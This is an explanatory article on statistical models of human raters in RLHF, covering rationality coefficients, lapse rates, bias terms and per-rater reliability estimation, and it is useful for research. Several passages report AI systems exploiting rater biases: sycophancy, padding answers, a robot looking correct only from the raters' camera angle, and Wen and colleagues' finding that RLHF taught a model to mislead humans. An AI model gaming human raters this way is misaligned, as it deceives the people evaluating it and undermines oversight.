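# Estimating noise and bias parameters of human raters from preference data

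## What is a model of a human rater?

A model of a human rater is a formula for the probability that a person comparing two outputs of an AI system will prefer the first. Developers use such formulas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models and other systems on people's judgements. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Raters are also called annotators, labellers or workers in the literature.

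Some of a rater's mistakes are random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Others are systematic, such as favouring longer or more confident answers whether or not they are better. A rater model gives each kind of error its own parameter, and researchers try to estimate those parameters from the raters' choices.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential version of the procedure. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, usually taking three to five seconds. Every answer except "can't compare" became a training example called a *comparison label*, a record that one rater preferred one of two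 items (a tie counted as half a vote for each). A neural network, the *reward model*, gave each clip a score, and the researchers adjusted the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learned to behave in ways that scored well, and the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time.

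With language models, the rater reads a prompt and compares two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common scales. One has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other has eight points and no tie, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic used it in early work. Developers commonly reduce the answer to "A won" or "B won" before they train the reward model. Outside firms often supply the raters, who follow detailed written instructions, and deliver the labels in weekly batches. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it, which limits what outsiders can check about how raters choose.

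A reward model learns from raters' choices but outputs a number, which estimates an item's *reward* r, the hidden score that the comparisons are supposed to reflect. A label favouring A over B could mean that A is much better, that it is slightly better, or that it is worse and the rater made a mistake. To infer scores from choices, a developer has to assume something about how raters turn scores into choices.

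A model of a human rater has to assign probabilities to the rater's choices, because people don't always choose the same response when they judge a pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use what they remember about a user, participants judged 75 pairs of responses a second time and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of them. The simplest assumption, that a rater always picks the response with the higher reward, can't explain why someone picks A on one day and B on another if the rewards are fixed.

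### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the items are equally good, each is preferred in half the labels, and as the difference grows, the better item's share rises towards 100%. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

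Suppose that A is better than B by 1 unit of reward. Then σ(1) is about 0.73, and A wins 73% of the labels.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains the curve with a simple model of perception. The rater perceives each item's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the item with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the logistic formula gives the exact probability of picking A. Other distributions give slightly different curves. In every version, the disturbance is as likely to help A as to help B, whatever the two items look like.

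*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a different defence. It considers a person whose choices are good enough on average but not always the best, and derives the maximum-entropy distribution over choices, which is the one that meets this condition while assuming as little else as possible. The result is again the exponential family of rules to which the Bradley-Terry model belongs. This is a good argument for someone who knows nothing more about the rater's errors. It is weaker for a developer who already suspects that raters like long answers, because the formula doesn't account for that suspicion.

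### Adding β, lapses and bias

The first addition is the *rationality coefficient* β, a multiplier on the reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)])

At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at very high values the better item almost always wins. The plain Bradley-Terry model amounts to setting β at 1. Halve it to 0.5 and A's share falls from 73% to 62%. A still wins the majority, as it would at any β above zero, and independent votes make the majority more dependable. If eleven such raters each label the pair, most of them will favour A about 80% of the time; with 101 raters the figure is above 99%. A low β costs a developer extra labels and leaves the ranking intact. (Labels alone show only the product of β and the reward difference, so measuring β itself takes some outside knowledge of the reward scale.)

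The second addition deals with very easy comparisons. Under the plain formula with β = 1, a rater who faces a reward difference of 10 picks the worse item about once in 22,000 tries. People are more careless than that, and a model that thinks such slips nearly impossible will shrink its estimate of the reward difference after a single wrong click. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, on the ground that human error does not fade to nothing as the difference becomes extreme. This share of random answers is the *lapse rate*, written λ:

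P(A preferred to B) = (1 − λ) × σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)]) + λ/2

The last term is there because half of the random answers go to A by chance. With λ at 10%, A wins 71% of the labels in the example, and no item can win more than 95%, however good it is. A lapse rate moves every probability towards one half, so it too leaves A with the majority.

The third addition behaves differently. A *bias term* b shifts choices towards a feature x of the items, such as length or position on the screen, apart from the reward:

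P(A preferred to B) = (1 − λ) × σ(β × [r(A) − r(B)] + b × [x(A) − x(B)]) + λ/2

Suppose again that β = 1 and there are no lapses, but B is one unit longer than A and b = 1.5. A's quality contributes +1 and B's length contributes −1.5, so a rater prefers A with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the worse answer wins most of the labels. More labels make this worse in one respect, because they narrow the statistical uncertainty around the wrong figure. The 95% interval for A's share is roughly 28% to 47% after 100 labels and 37% to 39% after 10,000. Adding raters who share the preference for length doesn't help either.

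The table gives the share of labels that A wins under each model at three levels of difficulty. B is one unit longer than A in every case.

| Rater | A and B equally good | A better by 1 | A better by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 73% | 98% |
| β = 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| β = 1, lapse rate 10% | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| β = 1, bias of 1.5 towards B's length | 18% | 38% | 92% |

In the last column, the biased rater is almost indistinguishable from the careless one. They differ on close comparisons, where the reward has little effect and length determines the biased rater's choice.

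Something like this may happen among experts. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. In the 5,168 comparisons with full data, length together with the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness explained the choices slightly better than their scores for accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where higher is better). Elhassan and colleagues warn that further votes could produce a more confident ranking that still fails to track safety. This may not be the A-against-B case, however, because clinicians seldom chose an answer that they had themselves scored as strictly worse on harmlessness (4.0% of comparisons) or accuracy (2.1%). These low figures do not rule that case out, since the same person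 gave the scores and made the choice, and a bias could have affected both.

The words "apart from the reward" are also hard to apply. A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra length doesn't make them better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts assess legal work, points out that good legal writing covers edge cases and fine distinctions, and so may need to be longer. Because the original labels couldn't show whether experts preferred length itself or the better content that came with it, the study collected 300 extra comparisons that reversed which answer was longer. Whether a given x belongs in b or in r depends on what the developer means by a good answer.

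### The noisy-rational rater and the exploitably biased rater

A *noisy-rational* rater makes random errors that become rarer as the reward difference grows. The Bradley-Terry model with any positive β describes such a rater, and adding a small lapse rate matters only on easy pairs. Some evidence fits this description. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response in 73.9% of repeats when they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better".

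An *exploitable bias* is a systematic error that an AI system can trigger through its own outputs to get better labels, and an exploitably biased rater is one who has such a bias. A preference for longer answers is exploitable because the model can write more. A preference for an assertive tone is too, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without outside help. Lambert adds sycophancy, meaning flattery of the user or agreement with the user's stated beliefs at the expense of truth, and a tendency to judge a response by its opening words. A preference for the answer on the left is not exploitable, because a language model can't control where the interface puts its answer. A developer can also cancel that bias by shuffling positions.

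Kaufmann and colleagues also recount a case from robotics in which the agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the camera angle the raters had. With language models, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea by swapping the reward. When they rewarded a model only for answers that were in fact correct, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or even fell. Under the original, imperfect reward, approval had risen much more, and so had the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. (A system might also gain by changing what raters want, which is a separate worry.)

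Random error in the labels mostly means that a developer needs more of them to train an AI system, because the errors average out over enough labels and the reward model still ranks A above B. But the reward model learns an exploitable bias as if it were quality, and training then steers the system towards whatever triggers that bias.

Researchers disagree about how well a noisy-rational model can represent human error. Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, report that it can approximate many known systematic biases if β is estimated rather than assumed, and that estimating β improves the inferred reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating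 Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, likewise object that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. They give the example of Linda, whom psychologists described to people as a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Random noise does not explain why most people err in the same direction.

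In the example, lowering β can have the same effect as a bias that only weakens the preference for A. A bias of 0.5 towards B gives A a 62% chance of winning, exactly as halving β does. But no β from zero upwards takes A below 50%, so lowering β cannot reproduce a bias that reverses the preference. This difference would settle the dispute if researchers could see the rewards, but they have only the labels. If A won 38% of them, a researcher can suppose that A is better by 1 and the raters overvalue length by 1.5, or that the raters are noisy-rational and B is better by 0.5. Both suppositions give σ(−0.5), so this win rate alone cannot show which is true, although the system should be trained to prefer A under the first and B under the second.

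## How is a rationality coefficient estimated?

Researchers usually estimate β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the recorded labels most probable. Let d be the reward of the item that the rater preferred minus the reward of the item that the rater rejected. If the rater's errors are independent of one another, the probability of n labels (the likelihood) is a product with one factor for each label:

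L = σ(β × d₁) × σ(β × d₂) × ... × σ(β × dₙ)

A higher β makes the label more probable when the rater picks the better item (d > 0) and less probable when the rater picks the worse one (d < 0). The best-fitting β balances these effects, so it is higher for raters who err less often.

β is difficult to estimate because the rewards must be estimated from the same labels, and β and the reward differences enter the likelihood only as a product. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves each factor of the likelihood unchanged, because σ(2β × d/2) = σ(β × d), where d is the reward difference.

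Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. A then beats B in 73% of labels and C in 88%. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with a β of 0.5 give the same percentages. Collecting more labels can't distinguish these versions, because both give every label the same probability. The product of β and the reward differences is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited labels would determine it, but β alone is not. The labels do show that A's lead over C is twice its lead over B, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change that ratio.

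It follows that a developer who sets β to 1 in an ordinary reward model isn't claiming anything about how rational the raters are. The setting only chooses a unit: one unit of reward is the gap at which raters pick the better item 73% of the time. Noisier raters would produce smaller fitted rewards in the same order. (Real training does not leave the scale entirely free. Christiano and colleagues, for example, penalised large weights in their network, which tends to shrink the rewards.)

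### Fixing the scale

The simplest remedy is to impose a scale by normalising the rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, a common preparation for reinforcement learning. β then has a definite value, but it depends on the items. Suppose a rater has a β of 1 on responses whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The developer then collects labels on a more uniform set of responses, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the old scale. Normalising the new rewards doubles every difference, so the fitted β falls to 0.5 although the rater hasn't changed.

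Raters who judge the same items can be compared without any such convention. Suppose Kim prefers A to B 73% of the time and Lee does so 62% of the time. Taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), inverts the logistic function and gives β × d, which is about 1.0 for Kim and 0.5 for Lee. Because they judged the same pair, d cancels in the ratio, so Kim's β is about twice Lee's. The absolute values of β remain unknown. They could be 1 for Kim and 0.5 for Lee if A is better by 1, or 10 and 5 if A is better by 0.1.

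Estimating even the ratio takes a lot of data. With 100 labels from each rater, its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5, and with 1,000 from each it runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. Raters won't judge one pair 1,000 times, so researchers pool many pairs, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* does by fitting item rewards and each worker's reliability together. The cancellation also requires Kim and Lee to want the same thing. If Lee cares less about whatever makes A better, d is smaller for him, and this difference in taste shows up as a lower estimated β.

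To estimate the level of β, a researcher needs information about the rewards that doesn't come from the labels. One source is a calibration task, in which the researcher tells the rater what to reward and so knows every reward difference d in advance. If one item's reward is higher by 2 and the rater picks that item 73% of the time, then β × 2 is about 1.0 and β is about 0.5.

### Testing calibration

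Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β through calibration improves the inferred reward. The tasks used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour earned a set number of points. A person could compare two routes, demonstrate a route, or stop an agent partway along one. Since steering an agent may be much harder than comparing finished routes, the researchers fitted a separate β for each type of feedback, using five answers on each of four known rewards. They then collected five answers about a new reward and inferred it in three ways: with a default β of 1, with the fitted β, and with perfect knowledge of how the person chose. All the rewards had the same overall size, so the default of 1 was a real assumption about the person here.

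With simulated noisy-rational people, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the people made many errors.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. One simulated person undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. In that test, regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the agent missed, was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the bias. Fitting β also helped with comparisons by people who undervalued later rewards, but not with demonstrations by people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. At some levels of bias, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, so fitting β could not recover the right reward. This happened even in a case where the noisy-rational formula fitted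 the biased behaviour closely. None of the simulations included a preference for a feature that earns no reward, such as length, so they provide little evidence that fitting β would help with exploitable biases of that kind.

There is less evidence from real people. Seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the researchers fitted β on four rewards before testing it on the fifth. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). Participants gave demonstrations under time pressure, with an agent that kept sliding if they did nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, could see how long each route spent on each colour, and made few mistakes, so there was little error for β to describe.

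β is also hard to estimate for accurate raters. If a rater answers all 20 questions correctly, the likelihood keeps rising with β and has no maximum. If the better item is better by 2 in every question, this record is compatible with any β above about 0.9.

Calibration also requires a person to adopt someone else's reward. Ghosal and colleagues describe this as having to "incept" a reward into a person's head, and note that it may be difficult outside settings such as a driving simulator. A rater can easily follow a rule that red tiles earn 3 points, but it is much less clear how to give someone a known reward for the quality of an essay, or whether a β measured on tiles would apply to essays. Ghosal and colleagues note that one could instead fit β to ordinary feedback by averaging over the possible rewards. That removes the need for calibration, but the scale then comes from the researcher's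 assumptions about which rewards are plausible.

### The harm of overestimating β

Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, because it makes each of the rater's mistakes count as strong evidence. Suppose a researcher knows that one of two items is better by 1, considers both possibilities equally likely, and sees a single label for B. A is actually better, and the rater's β is 0.5, so the rater makes this mistake 38% of the time. The label raises the researcher's confidence in B from 50% to 62% if they use the correct β, but to over 99% if they assume a β of 5.

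Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under the true reward, the probability that the model assigns to a person's suboptimal choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward is still among the best-fitting rewards at any assumed β, however low. They therefore advise researchers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

Their own results include exceptions to that advice. Underestimating β barely affected the agent's behaviour in the simulations, but it made the inferred reward values less accurate. It also did harm when the system chose which kind of question to ask next. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A system that assumed 1 throughout could not identify comparisons as its best source. With participants' feedback, too, the benefit of fitting β was clearest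 when the system chose between comparisons and demonstrations (p = 0.0001).

If a reward model's scale is free, assuming a β that is too high by the same factor for every label shrinks the fitted rewards but does not change their order. Pooling labels of unequal quality under one β is still harmful, because it gives a careless rater's mistakes as much weight as a careful rater's judgements.

### A low β or a lapse rate?

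On comparisons of ordinary difficulty, a lapse rate λ has almost the same effect as a lower β. The table shows how often each of two raters picks the better item. One has a β of 1 and answers at random 10% of the time, and the other has a β of 0.885 and never lapses.

| Reward difference | β = 1, lapse rate 10% | β = 0.885, no lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 84% | 85% |
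| 4 | 93% | 97% |
| 8 | 95% | 99.9% |

The two raters can be told apart only on very easy pairs, where the lapsing rater's accuracy levels off at 95% and the other rater's approaches 100%. At a difference of 8, the lapsing rater mislabels about five pairs in 100, and the other mislabels about one in 1,000.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes a model of reversed labels that looks different but comes to the same thing. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the rater reports the label that the Bradley-Terry model generates with probability q and the opposite label otherwise:

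P(A preferred to B) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

Because the two σ terms add up to 1, this is the lapse formula with β at 1 and q equal to 1 − λ/2. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time is therefore indistinguishable from one who reverses 5% of their labels. However, the reversal model can also describe a rater who reverses most of their labels, perhaps maliciously, by setting q below one half. No lapse rate between 0 and 100% can reproduce that.

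A developer who leaves out the lapse rate may badly underestimate β. Suppose the lapsing rater from the table labels equal numbers of hard pairs, with a known difference of 1, and easy pairs, with a known difference of 8. A fit without lapses gives a β of about 0.41 instead of 1 to account for the careless errors on the easy pairs. It therefore predicts 60% accuracy on the hard pairs, where the rater achieves 71%.

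Psychologists met the same problem in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli of measured strength. They fit curves of accuracy against stimulus strength, and the slope of the curve corresponds to β. Wichmann and Hill showed in 2001 that ignoring lapses can severely bias the slope, according to a summary from the University of Mississippi. They also claimed that estimating the lapse rate along with the slope essentially removes the bias. Prins tried to replicate this in 2012 and instead found systematic errors in the slopes. The guide to the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, attributes such failures to experiments that have few or no trials near the top of the curve and so provide almost no information about lapses.

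One remedy is to include *catch trials*, comparisons so easy that an attentive person should never get them wrong. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes their use for estimating lapse rates. A small number of catch trials gives only a rough estimate. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16, so a single error implied a lapse rate of 12.5%. A person who lapses 10% of the time would still have a 44% chance of getting all 16 right. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes about 1,800 catch trials, which is feasible for a whole workforce but not for one rater.

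With AI outputs, a developer must also establish that a pair is easy without relying on the labels under study. A 95% win rate on one pair could reflect a large difference with some lapses or a moderate difference with none. Comparisons that share items can help distinguish these cases. If the lapsing rater from the table picks A over B 93% of the time and B over C 93% of the time, a model without lapses adds the log-odds and predicts that the rater will pick A over C 99.5% of the time, but the actual rate is 95%.

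Errors on easy pairs may not be lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that they can also come from low sensitivity or from an experiment whose easiest items weren't easy enough, so it counts errors as lapses only if they persist at the very top of the curve. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, a study of rats and simulated choosers, adds a cause that matters more here, the systematic influence of earlier trials on later choices. An estimated lapse rate can therefore include some bias as well as inattention.

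### When β depends on the question

A single β per rater assumes that the rater is equally reliable on every subject. A doctor may be far more accurate than a lawyer on medical answers and far less accurate on legal ones, and then no fixed ratio between their β values fits both. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace the constant with a function of the comparison itself:

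P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(A, B) × [r(A) − r(B)])

Each rater has their own function for β, which is highest on the comparisons they know best and lower elsewhere. This changes how much each label counts. On close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to β squared, so about 25 labels at a β of 0.2 provide as much information as one at a β of 1.

To see how much expertise could matter, Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained agents on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated raters with different specialities supplied the labels. On the walking task, the final score averaged 259 when the system picked a rater at random and 890 when it always picked the rater with the highest β for the question. On the pole task, the average rose from 396 to 756, though with standard deviations above 330 across only five runs. Avoiding questions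 that fell between specialities, where every rater had a low β, gave mixed results.

These gains show the value of knowing each rater's expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman set the β functions by hand and gave the system access to them, which they acknowledge would be impossible with real people. They suggest inferring expertise from how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions, or training a network alongside the reward model to predict it. Their preliminary work indicated that this would be hard.

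If the rationality coefficient β can take any positive value on each pair, a win rate of 73% fits both a large reward difference with a low β and a small difference with a high β. Even unlimited labels would then show only which item is better, not by how much. Researchers have to restrict how β varies, for example by assuming that it is constant within a subject, or bring in outside information such as qualifications or test scores.

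*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, presented at a 2024 workshop, applies a similar idea to language models. It notes that reward models often give too much weight to length or to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, partly because raters lack the knowledge to judge. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's answer is likely to match what that rater values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. This adjustment depends on a good estimate of what raters know. Whether lowering β is a safe response to a suspected bias is a separate question.

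### Can response times supply preference strength?

Most RLHF datasets contain too few labels per pair to estimate a win rate, so they show which item a rater preferred but not how strongly. Response times might help, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are quicker than others, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons by response time only against that rater's other comparisons. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster choices. If a rater took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the model should give the first pair a larger reward difference, but the method doesn't assume how much larger.

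Response times used in this way give information about the relative sizes of reward differences. Even a complete and accurate ranking of those differences would not determine the overall scale, since doubling every reward preserves the ranking. Response times can therefore improve the reward estimates without determining β.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times made it notably worse, which suggests that the times were responsible for the improvement. But the simulations assumed a link between response speed and preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful signal in MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They suspect that the task obscured the signal, because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities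 separately and justify their answers.

Using the workers' own reports of a "slight" or "clear" preference didn't clearly help either. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four workers who judged each pair raised the score by 3.0 points. It also let the method match the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needed several people to label it.

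## How is noise estimated for each rater?

Raters in a large group, such as MultiPref's 227 crowdworkers, are unlikely to be equally careful, so researchers often estimate each rater's reliability along with the rewards. They can do this without questions that have known answers. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, the labels of a rater who repeatedly chooses the opposite will fit the pattern badly, and the model can give them less weight.

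### Reversed choices or a separate β

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model of this kind, now known as Crowd-BT. Each rater k has a reliability q between 0 and 1:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = qₖ × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − qₖ) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is the reversal formula from *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, with a separate q for each rater. A rater with a q of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with a q of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with a q of 0 reverses every choice. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) uses the same formula and cautions that a "fully reliable" worker considers each pair carefully but can still pick the worse item when the two are close.

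The *heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model* gives each rater a separate β instead. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, write it as:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(βₖ × [r(A) − r(B)])

In this model, β can also be negative, which describes a rater who can tell the items apart but reports the opposite preference, perhaps to sabotage the ranking.

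The two formulas agree exactly for a Bradley-Terry rater (q = 1, β = 1), a random one (q = 0.5, β = 0) and a fully reversed one (q = 0, β = −1). Between those points they give different probabilities for easy pairs. For example, a Crowd-BT rater with q = 0.8 and a rater with β = 0.57 both pick the better item 64% of the time when it is better by 1. When it is better by 4, the Crowd-BT rater picks it 79% of the time and the β rater 91%. At a difference of 8, they pick it 80% and 99% of the time. The Crowd-BT rater never exceeds 80%, however easy the pair. Like a lapse rate, this ceiling keeps a single wrong click on an easy pair from changing the fitted rewards much.

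Jin and colleagues justify their model by arguing that errors arise when people perceive the items, and that some people perceive them less precisely than others. Their model also extends naturally to rankings of three or more items, unlike Crowd-BT. Crowd-BT seems to better describe raters who misread the instructions or click the wrong button, since those mistakes don't become rarer on easy pairs.

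### How BoRaEM fits rewards and raters together

Finding the best β for each rater would be easy if the rewards were known, as would finding the best rewards if the β values were known. Finding both at once is harder because the likelihood can have several peaks. Jin and colleagues alternate between small adjustments to the rewards and to the β values. BoRaEM, the 2026 algorithm from *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fits the same formula but replaces the small adjustments with exact solutions to a simpler problem.

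The estimation starts with every reward at 0 and every β at 0.8. The positive sign matters because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone don't determine which end of the ranking is the top. Starting every β at 0.8 amounts to assuming that most raters are trying to pick the better item.

The next step is the *E-step* (E for expectation), which makes the logistic formula easier to handle. For each label, let d again be the reward of the preferred item minus that of the rejected one, and let z = β × d at the current estimates. The algorithm calculates a number κ for the label:

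κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), or 1/4 when z = 0

The tanh function is a rescaled version of σ that runs from −1 to 1. κ falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.19 at z = 2 and 0.12 at z = 4. While κ stays fixed, the algorithm can replace each label's logistic term with a quadratic one, ½βd − ½κβ²d², whose maximum takes only simple algebra to find. (The substitution relies on a statistical technique called Pólya-Gamma augmentation.)

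The algorithm then alternates between updating the rewards and updating the β values. To update the rewards, it turns each label into an estimate of an item's reward, which is 1/(2βκ) above the opponent's reward for a win and the same distance below it for a loss. An item's new reward is the average of these estimates, each weighted by β²κ, and the algorithm solves for all the items together. At equal κ, a label from a rater with a β of 0.4 has a quarter of the weight of a label from a rater with a β of 0.8, and a label from a rater with a β of 0 has none. A small penalty pulls the rewards slightly towards zero.

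The update for each rater's β is a single fraction, with both sums running over that rater's labels:

βₖ = ½ × Σd / (Σκd² + 1)

The sum of d grows when the rater agrees with the current ranking and shrinks when they disagree. The 1 in the denominator comes from the *prior*, an assumption about β made before seeing the labels, which here is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a rater labels 19 pairs with a reward difference of 1 and picks the better item in 14 of them. The sum of d is 14 − 5 = 9, and κ is about 0.24, so β is 4.5 / (4.5 + 1), or 0.82. If the rewards stay fixed, repeating the update barely changes β. Without the prior, the estimate would settle at 1.03.

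(The published pseudocode puts the β update first. On the first pass this would set every β to 0, because every reward is still 0, and the fit would never move. The rewards have to come first on that pass.)

After several alternations, the algorithm shifts the rewards so that their mean is 0, divides them by their root mean square and multiplies every β by that same root mean square. This renormalisation fixes the scale without changing any probability. The algorithm then returns to the E-step with the new estimates, and stops when the average log-likelihood improves by less than one millionth.

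*Finding the Signal in the Spam* proves that each round ends close to the best solution of its simplified problem, but only under restrictive conditions. All rewards must lie within 0.1 of zero, so a rater with a β of 1 would prefer the best item to the worst only 55% of the time. The required number of labels also grows with the product of the number of raters and the number of items, and this product is about 37 million for the larger of the two datasets tested. The case for BoRaEM therefore rests mainly on its performance in practice.

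### Tests on faces and reading passages

In the FaceAge test dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons among 9,150 photographs of faces, picking the older person. In the Passage test dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons among 472 texts, picking the one that was harder to read. The table shows the percentage of item pairs that each model's fitted rewards ordered correctly, judged by the people's real ages and the texts' standard reading levels.

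| Model | What it estimates about each rater | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | Nothing | 78.04 | 65.22 |
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| BARP | Bias towards groups of items | 79.08 | 68.19 |
| FactorBT | Reliability and bias | 79.16 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | Share of reversed choices | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | β, with normally distributed errors | 79.17 | 69.30 |
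| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | β | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM | β | 79.21 | 69.59 |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM beats the plain Bradley-Terry model by only 0.20 percentage points, probably in part because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference, so few bad raters remained. Scores this close also make it hard to tell which model describes the raters correctly. BoRaEM and the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model score almost the same, as expected, because they share a formula. BoRaEM's clearer advantage is speed, at about 7 seconds compared with 83.

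Estimating reliability helped more on Passage, a dataset from the 2013 paper that introduced Crowd-BT. Crowd-BT had the highest accuracy there, two points above the plain model and 0.43 above BoRaEM. Frequent worker mistakes even on easy pairs could explain the lead, but this was not tested. The accuracies were reported without margins of error, so the gap between Crowd-BT and BoRaEM may be due to chance.

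The researchers then added simulated spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44% of the raters. Some chose at random, some favoured one side of the screen and some reversed their answers. The plain Bradley-Terry model, Rank Centrality and BARP performed much worse. The three models that give each rater a β held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. The β models can handle the screen-side spammers without a bias term if positions are random, because someone who always picks the left photograph is then right about half the time and their fitted β is close to 0.

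Estimating a parameter for every rater can also make the ranking worse. In simulations with 500 raters, 100 items and no reversed raters, BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model were less accurate than the plain model when labels were scarce, because they had too many parameters to estimate from the data. When the simulated β values ranged from −1 to 1, so that about half of the raters tended to choose the worse item, these models did better than the plain model even with 2,000 labels (four per rater).

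These scores measure how well a model recovers a known order of items, not how accurately it estimates β. This is true even in the simulations, where the researchers set every β themselves. A model can rank the items well even if its β estimates are poor for many raters, because each item's reward depends on labels from many people.

### How many labels does one rater need?

The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. If the rewards are known and all n pairs have the same reward difference d, the standard error of a rater's β is roughly:

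SE = 1 / √(n × d² × p × (1 − p)), where p = σ(β × d)

Suppose that β is 1 and every reward difference is 1, so p is 0.73. Passage averages 19 labels per rater, which gives a standard error of about 0.52. The 95% interval is from about 0 to 2, so the labels barely distinguish this rater from someone choosing at random. FaceAge averages 61 labels, which gives a standard error of about 0.29 and an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 510 labels.

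These figures are optimistic because the rewards aren't known in practice, and raters with fewer labels than average have larger standard errors. The standard error also depends on which pairs the rater labels. With a β of 1, the most informative pairs have a reward difference of about 2.4, where the rater picks the better item 92% of the time. Nineteen labels on such pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.35, while nineteen on pairs with a difference of 0.2 would raise it to 2.3, because even a careful rater is close to guessing on them.

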